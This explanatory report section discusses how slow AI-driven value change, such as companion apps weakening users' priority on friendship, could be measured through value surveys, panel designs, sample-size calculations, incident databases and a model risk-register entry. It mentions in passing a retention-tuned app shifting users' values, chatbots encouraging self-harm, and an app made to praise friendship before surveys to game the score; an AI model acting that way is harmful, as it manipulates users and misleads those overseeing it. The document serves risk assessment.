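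*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes an economic model in which some people cooperate only if they expect others to. An AI system that stops its user from cheating makes cooperation safe for them. But selfish people gain more from the arrangement, so the share of cooperators falls over time, until nobody uses the system and the population is more selfish than when it started. If people can refuse to deal with one another, cooperation can sometimes survive without this effect.

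### Telling slow recovery from none

The models make slow recovery more plausible than permanent change, which generally requires people to learn only from AI or from people it has influenced. Nobody has shown that any society is close to that, or that values recover when AI use stops, so a reviewer who wrote either "reversible" or "irreversible" in a risk register today would be guessing. The table lists observations that would improve that guess.

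| What to observe | Would favour recovery | Would favour permanence |
|---|---|---|
| People who gave up an AI companion, compared with similar people who never had one | Their values become more alike again | The difference remains after several years |
| Communities that use little AI | They persist, and outsiders borrow from them | They shrink, or adopt the same new priorities anyway |
| Models from rival companies | They influence people in different directions | They influence people in the same direction |
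| Young people | They question the new priorities | They vary less than their parents did and see nothing to question |
| Organisations that try working without AI | They can still reach decisions | They can't, or nobody is willing to try |

The most direct comparison is between former users and people who never used the product, but it would take a long time. In the illustration with experience added, people's rating of friendship falls to a low of 55.6 after 28 rounds. It eventually returns to 60, but in the first 20 rounds after the low point it rises by only a quarter of a point. If a round were a month, researchers who followed these people for those 20 months would probably not detect any recovery.

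## Whether value change can be measured and entered in risk registers

Researchers can measure a change in values that is too slow to show up in twenty months if they survey enough people for long enough. For more than forty years, social scientists have surveyed large samples of people about their values, mostly to compare countries and generations. They did not design these surveys to detect the effects of a product, so anyone who uses them for that has to work around several gaps.

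### What the surveys record

The World Values Survey has the broadest coverage. Its researchers have completed seven waves in over 90 countries since 1981, asking about religion, democracy, gender equality and well-being, according to EUI's *World Values Survey* guide. People also rate how important friends are to them. According to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey* page, an eighth wave began in January 2024 and should finish in 2026. The waves have therefore started about six years apart on average. Most countries question new people each time, so the results can show that a country's average has moved but not which people changed.

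Rahman and colleagues used Schwartz's questionnaire in their chatbot experiment. It is also a regular part of the European Social Survey, which has run every two years since 2002. Two of its current items measure benevolence, the value that the companion app might weaken. One describes a person who wants to help "the people close to them", and the other describes a person who wants people they know to have full confidence in them.

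*Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes a major change to the Human Values Scale. From the 2025–26 round, 20 new, shorter items replace the 21 used in the first eleven rounds, and people fill in the form themselves instead of answering an interviewer. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. The timing is unlucky because the old series ends just as chatbots were becoming common, and the new one has no measurements from before then. Sommer and colleagues expect the relative importance of values to look much the same under the new wording, but nobody can confirm this until the data are in.

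A panel, which questions the same people repeatedly, can show who changed. The German Socio-Economic Panel, which returns to the same households every year, included the new Schwartz items for the first time in 2025. The Dutch part of the World Values Survey also has a panel, with measurements in 2012, 2020 and 2026 according to Boukes in *World Value Survey*. The first two came before ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

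Questions about AI use mostly appear elsewhere. The European Social Survey (2024) lists media and internet use among the subjects of every round, but an hour online could be spent reading a newspaper or using a companion app. ARK's *Module* page shows that the Northern Ireland Life and Times survey asked people in 2025 how they use AI. IWM Tübingen, a German research institute, questioned the same people six times, two months apart. According to its *AI Trends Wave3 Survey*, the aim was to follow their use of AI and their perceptions of and attitudes towards it, which are not the same as values. A survey that repeatedly asked the same people what they value and how they use AI would be more useful, but there doesn't seem to be one yet.

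### Why a trend is hard to attribute to AI

If Europeans rated friendship lower in 2035 than in 2025, AI would be only one possible cause. The population might have grown older, new generations might have replaced old ones, or a recession might have changed the values of people of all ages. Statisticians can't fully separate these effects, because a person's age is the year of the survey minus the year of birth. The problem is worse if young people adopt AI first, since its effect will then look like a difference between generations.

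Comparing users with non-users of the same age avoids much of this, because both groups age by the same amount and live through the same events. But the users may have been different to begin with. CAIS, a German centre for internet research, notes that people's long-term values shape their attitudes to technology. Someone who never cared much for company may like a companion app for that reason. Heavy users would then value friendship less than other people do, even if the app had not changed anyone's values.

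The Dutch panel could help here if researchers found out which of its members later used AI companions. If those people were already losing interest in friends between 2012 and 2020, the apps can't have started the decline. The comparison after 2020 is harder to interpret because of the pandemic, which may have affected people who lived alone more than others.

People can also come to interpret the same question differently. Sommer and colleagues tested the new items in 21 interviews, some of them with Ukrainian refugees, who asked whether to describe themselves as they were before the war or as they had become, so the team added the word "now" to the instructions. Companion apps might create a problem that adding one word can't fix. A user who counts the app among "the people close to them" could give the same answer as three years ago while doing much less for her friends. Researchers could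 add a question about human friends, but every change of wording weakens the comparison with earlier years.

A newer problem with online surveys is that chatbots may be writing some of the answers. Even a few such answers matter when the effect is small. If 5% of the answers in a later round came from chatbots, and these rated friendship one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) lower than people do, the average would fall by 0.05 standard deviations even though no one's views had changed. Drawing a random sample from a population register keeps out automated programs that sign up for paid surveys, but it doesn't stop an invited person from pasting the questionnaire into a chatbot.

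### Designs that help

When a product reaches different places at different times, researchers can compare those places to estimate its effect. Suppose the companion app launches in the north of a country in 2027 and in the south in 2030. Between 2026 and 2029, the average rating of friendship falls by 0.08 standard deviations in the north and by 0.03 in the south. Whatever lowered the southern rating probably affected the north too, so the estimated effect of the launch is the remaining fall of 0.05 standard deviations.

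This estimate depends on the assumption that the two regions would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Researchers can check whether they did before 2027, but companies tend to launch first where they expect the most customers, and those places may already be changing faster. One advantage over studies of users is that the design includes people who never open the app, such as the fifteen singers who lost their choir. However, including them dilutes any effect on users. If a tenth of northerners used the app and nobody else changed, the users' ratings would have to fall by an average of 0.5 to lower the regional average by 0.05.

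Random assignment deals with prior differences more directly. A company with a waiting list could admit people by lottery and survey both the winners and those still waiting. Researchers could offer free subscriptions to randomly chosen people, although many would ignore the offer and some people who weren't offered one would buy the app anyway. The company could also give a random group of new users a version without the tuning for retention and keep them on it for several years. This would show the effect of the tuning, but not the effect of the app without it.

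### How many people it takes

Two conventions determine the size of such a study. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size they care about, which they call 80% power. In the standard formula, these conventions correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. For a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups, each group needs

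*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. With *d* = 0.05, this is 2 × 7.84 / 0.0025, or about 6,270 people per group.

A panel needs fewer people, because subtracting each person's first answer from their later one removes much of the lasting difference between people. If answers correlate at *r* over time, the required number is multiplied by 2(1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.7, the multiplier is 0.6, and each group needs about 3,760 people. The saving disappears at *r* = 0.5, which could well happen with a score based on only two questions. It also disappears if two fifths of the panel drop out, because researchers would then have to recruit 6,270 people per group to finish with 3,760. Dropout may also remove the people who matter most to the study, if those who lose interest in others become less willing to help researchers.

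A difference of 0.05 standard deviations is very small. On a six-point scale with a standard deviation of one point, it would result if one person in twenty lowered her answer by one step. It is still worth looking for because it may be growing. A steady drift of 0.02 a year reaches 0.05 in two and a half years and 0.4 in twenty. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person would by then rate friendship lower than about two thirds of people did at the start.

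| What the researchers want to detect | Single survey, people per group | Panel with *r* = 0.7, people per group |
|---|---|---|
| One year of drift (0.02) | 39,200 | 23,520 |
| Two and a half years (0.05) | 6,270 | 3,760 |
| Twenty years (0.4) | 98 | 59 |
| An effect of 0.05 on users, when a free offer persuades only one person in five to start | 156,800 | 94,080 |

The figures assume simple random samples, and real surveys usually need somewhat more people. A national survey of 1,500 people, split evenly into users and non-users, could reliably detect a difference of about 0.14, equivalent to seven years of drift.

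The drift is easiest to measure in the row for twenty years. By then, however, there may be no comparable people left who have not used AI, so that is also when the drift is hardest to attribute to AI.

A company with 3,760 people per group that compared each year's results only with the previous year's would have about a 20% chance of noticing a drift of 0.02. It could pass most of its annual reviews while its users' values moved a long way. To catch this, it has to compare every new result with the ratings users gave when they joined.

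### What incident databases can hold

Organisations often use records of past incidents to fill in a risk register. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes how the database's editors decide what to include. They define an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. They also accept "issues", which are alleged harms that have yet to happen or be detected.

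Editors have good reasons to require an event and an identifiable harm. Without an event, they can't tell whether two reports concern the same case, and without dates they can't tell whether a problem is becoming more common. If they didn't require a harm, any use of AI that someone disliked would qualify. The rule is hard to apply even to cases less vague than value change. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors could at least identify families who had lost money and children, but they could not say when the harm began or ended, or whether it was one incident or thousands.

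The database contains a few harms to society with no clear victim. One entry concerns a report that YouTube recommended videos alleging election fraud mostly to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues accept that it is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed. An editor could cite this entry as a precedent for the companion app, but researchers published a finding about YouTube, and nobody has published one about the app.

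*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, requires four things to identify AI harm: someone or something harmed, a harm that happened or could reasonably happen, an AI system, and a direct link between that system's behaviour and the harm. It distinguishes tangible harm, which others can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which others generally cannot observe directly. Intangible harm includes psychological harm and "loss of trust or belief", so a loss of interest in friends could qualify.

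The direct link is the harder condition to meet, because the harm must not have occurred without the AI system's behaviour. A randomised study could show this for a group of users on average, but not for any one of them. CSET's annotators also disagreed more about intangible harms than about tangible ones. In one case, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call the effect on viewers disappointment, and others would call it emotional distress.

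When Hoffmann and Frase adapted their framework to the AI Incident Database, they recorded only three kinds of intangible harm: harmful content such as misinformation, unequal treatment of protected groups, and violations of rights or democratic norms. They chose these partly because annotators could assess them with reasonable certainty. Limiting the categories this way is a sensible way to get consistent data, but it leaves out changes in people's values.

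The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses broader definitions. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) define an incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health (including mental health), critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. Because the definition includes circumstances, an incident need not be a single event, and a town that loses its choir might count as a harmed community. Perset and Aranda add that smaller incidents could accumulate and lead to a serious one. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, and it may lie in a system's design, training or operating context.

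In practice, the OECD collects a much narrower range of cases than its definitions cover. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that software looks for clusters of news articles about the same event, and language models then decide whether each cluster describes an incident or a hazard. The software adds articles for up to four days after an event. A change that takes three years produces no such cluster unless a study or lawsuit about it makes the news.

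The same bias shows in the AI Incident Database. Its page of automatic classifications under the MIT taxonomy covers 988 incidents, 948 of them in the five most common domains. That leaves at most 40 for human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harm combined, the domains where a coder would first look for slow effects on users and communities. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates the severity of each incident in the database, has added categories for psychological harm and for harm to people's knowledge. It cautions that its scale rates single incidents and so does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events.

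### What to log instead

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an incident count can miss. It estimates that in 2025 about four million conversations in the United States involved a chatbot that encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. A search of the AI Incident Database found 12 matching reports. The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

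They also separate harm from exposure, the opportunity for harm. Between 2024 and 2025, harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while conversations in which users raised the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell from roughly 60% to 33%. If a register recorded only the number of harmful conversations, chatbots would appear to be becoming more dangerous to each user.

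Mengesha and colleagues recommend that monitors begin with a question of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for the subjects at risk, their opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. For the companion app, the question might be "Among adults who have used the app weekly for a year, how many rate helping people close to them at least one step lower than when they joined, per calendar year?" Since answers vary by chance, the monitor needs the same count for a comparison group. If 18% of users and 15% of similar non-users had moved down, the relevant figure would be the difference of 3 percentage points, or 300,000 people among ten million users. The monitor should also count upward moves.

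For harms too diffuse or private for anyone to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from the companies. They also let analysts abstain when the evidence can't support even a rough estimate. Abstaining is right for value change at present, and recording "unknown" in a register is more useful than inventing a probability.

Without waiting for the surveys, a company can log a hazard whenever it keeps a design change that lengthens late-night sessions, and record how many people the change reached. It can also record complaints from users' relatives separately. These entries would not prove that values have changed, but an investigator could later use them to work out which users had received which version and when.

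### A register entry for the companion app

The table gives an illustrative entry. It treats the change as value drift, because the survey alone can't show whether the change is corrupt.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Users come to give friendship a lower priority because the company tunes the app for retention |
| Owner | The head of user protection, whose pay does not depend on retention and who can suspend a feature |
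| Likelihood | Unknown |
| Severity | Provisional: moderate if former users recover, high if they do not |
| Indicator | Change since joining in users' ratings of the two benevolence items, compared between the tuned app and a randomly assigned version without the tuning |
| Sample | 6,300 volunteers per group at the start, so that about 3,760 remain if two fifths drop out |
| Early signals | Hours of use, late-night sessions, time users report spending with friends, complaints from relatives |
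| Trigger | At a yearly survey, ratings in the tuned group have fallen behind by at least 0.035 standard deviations |
| Response | Stop new retention experiments and tell users; repeat the study with new volunteers; if the result holds, remove the tuning for everyone |
| Review | Every year for five years, including a follow-up of people who have left the app |

The trigger is 0.035 because survey results vary by chance. If the true difference were exactly 0.05, a trigger of 0.05 would miss it in half of all such studies. At this sample size, 0.035 is the smallest statistically significant difference. About one yearly survey in forty would still reach the trigger if the tuning had no effect, so the company repeats the study before it rebuilds the product.

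The entry also names a single value in advance. Schwartz's questionnaire covers 19 narrower values, and a company that tested all of them would find about one "significant" change by chance and could then pick whichever result suited it.

If the drift turns out to be real, a reviewer can apply the process test described earlier to decide whether to call it corruption.

Both groups use a companion app, so this entry's comparison cannot detect changes that even an untuned app would cause by being easier company than people. It also leaves out effects on the rest of the choir. A regulator would have to study both kinds of effect through staggered launches or a lottery for access, and a company has little reason to pay for either.

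### Who sees the answers

The objection that companies or governments could end up policing values also applies to measuring value change. A file linking a person's beliefs to their private chatbot conversations would be useful to a political party, an advertiser or a secret police force.

The danger in measuring people's values comes mainly from linking the results to records of their private conversations. Defenders can answer that academics have surveyed people's values for decades and published the results without giving governments much power over anyone, but those surveys rarely include such records.

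Less obviously, the indicator could also help people steer users' values. Wei Dai argued that attackers have an advantage because they can easily measure whether they have succeeded, and a yearly survey of users' values would give them that measurement. Even well-meaning engineers could misuse it. If their bonuses depended on the friendship score, they might have the app praise friendship in the week before each survey, which would raise the score without bringing users closer to their friends.

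Several safeguards would reduce these risks. A university or statistical office, rather than the company, could run the survey and hold the answers. The survey would need only 12,600 volunteers out of ten million users, about one in 800, and would not need to read anyone's conversations. The company would tell the survey team which version each volunteer used and for how long, and would get back only yearly averages for large groups, which are too slow and too coarse for tuning a product. The team could ask only about the values named in the register, publish the questions beforehand, and, when the study ends, delete the code that links each person's answers from year to year. A company that finds a drift may change its app, but it should have no authority to correct its users.

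These measures don't make a panel anonymous, because someone has to keep the code while the study runs. They also depend on courts that can stop a government from demanding the code. Without such courts, a company would do better to log its design changes and total hours of use, and not record its users' values.
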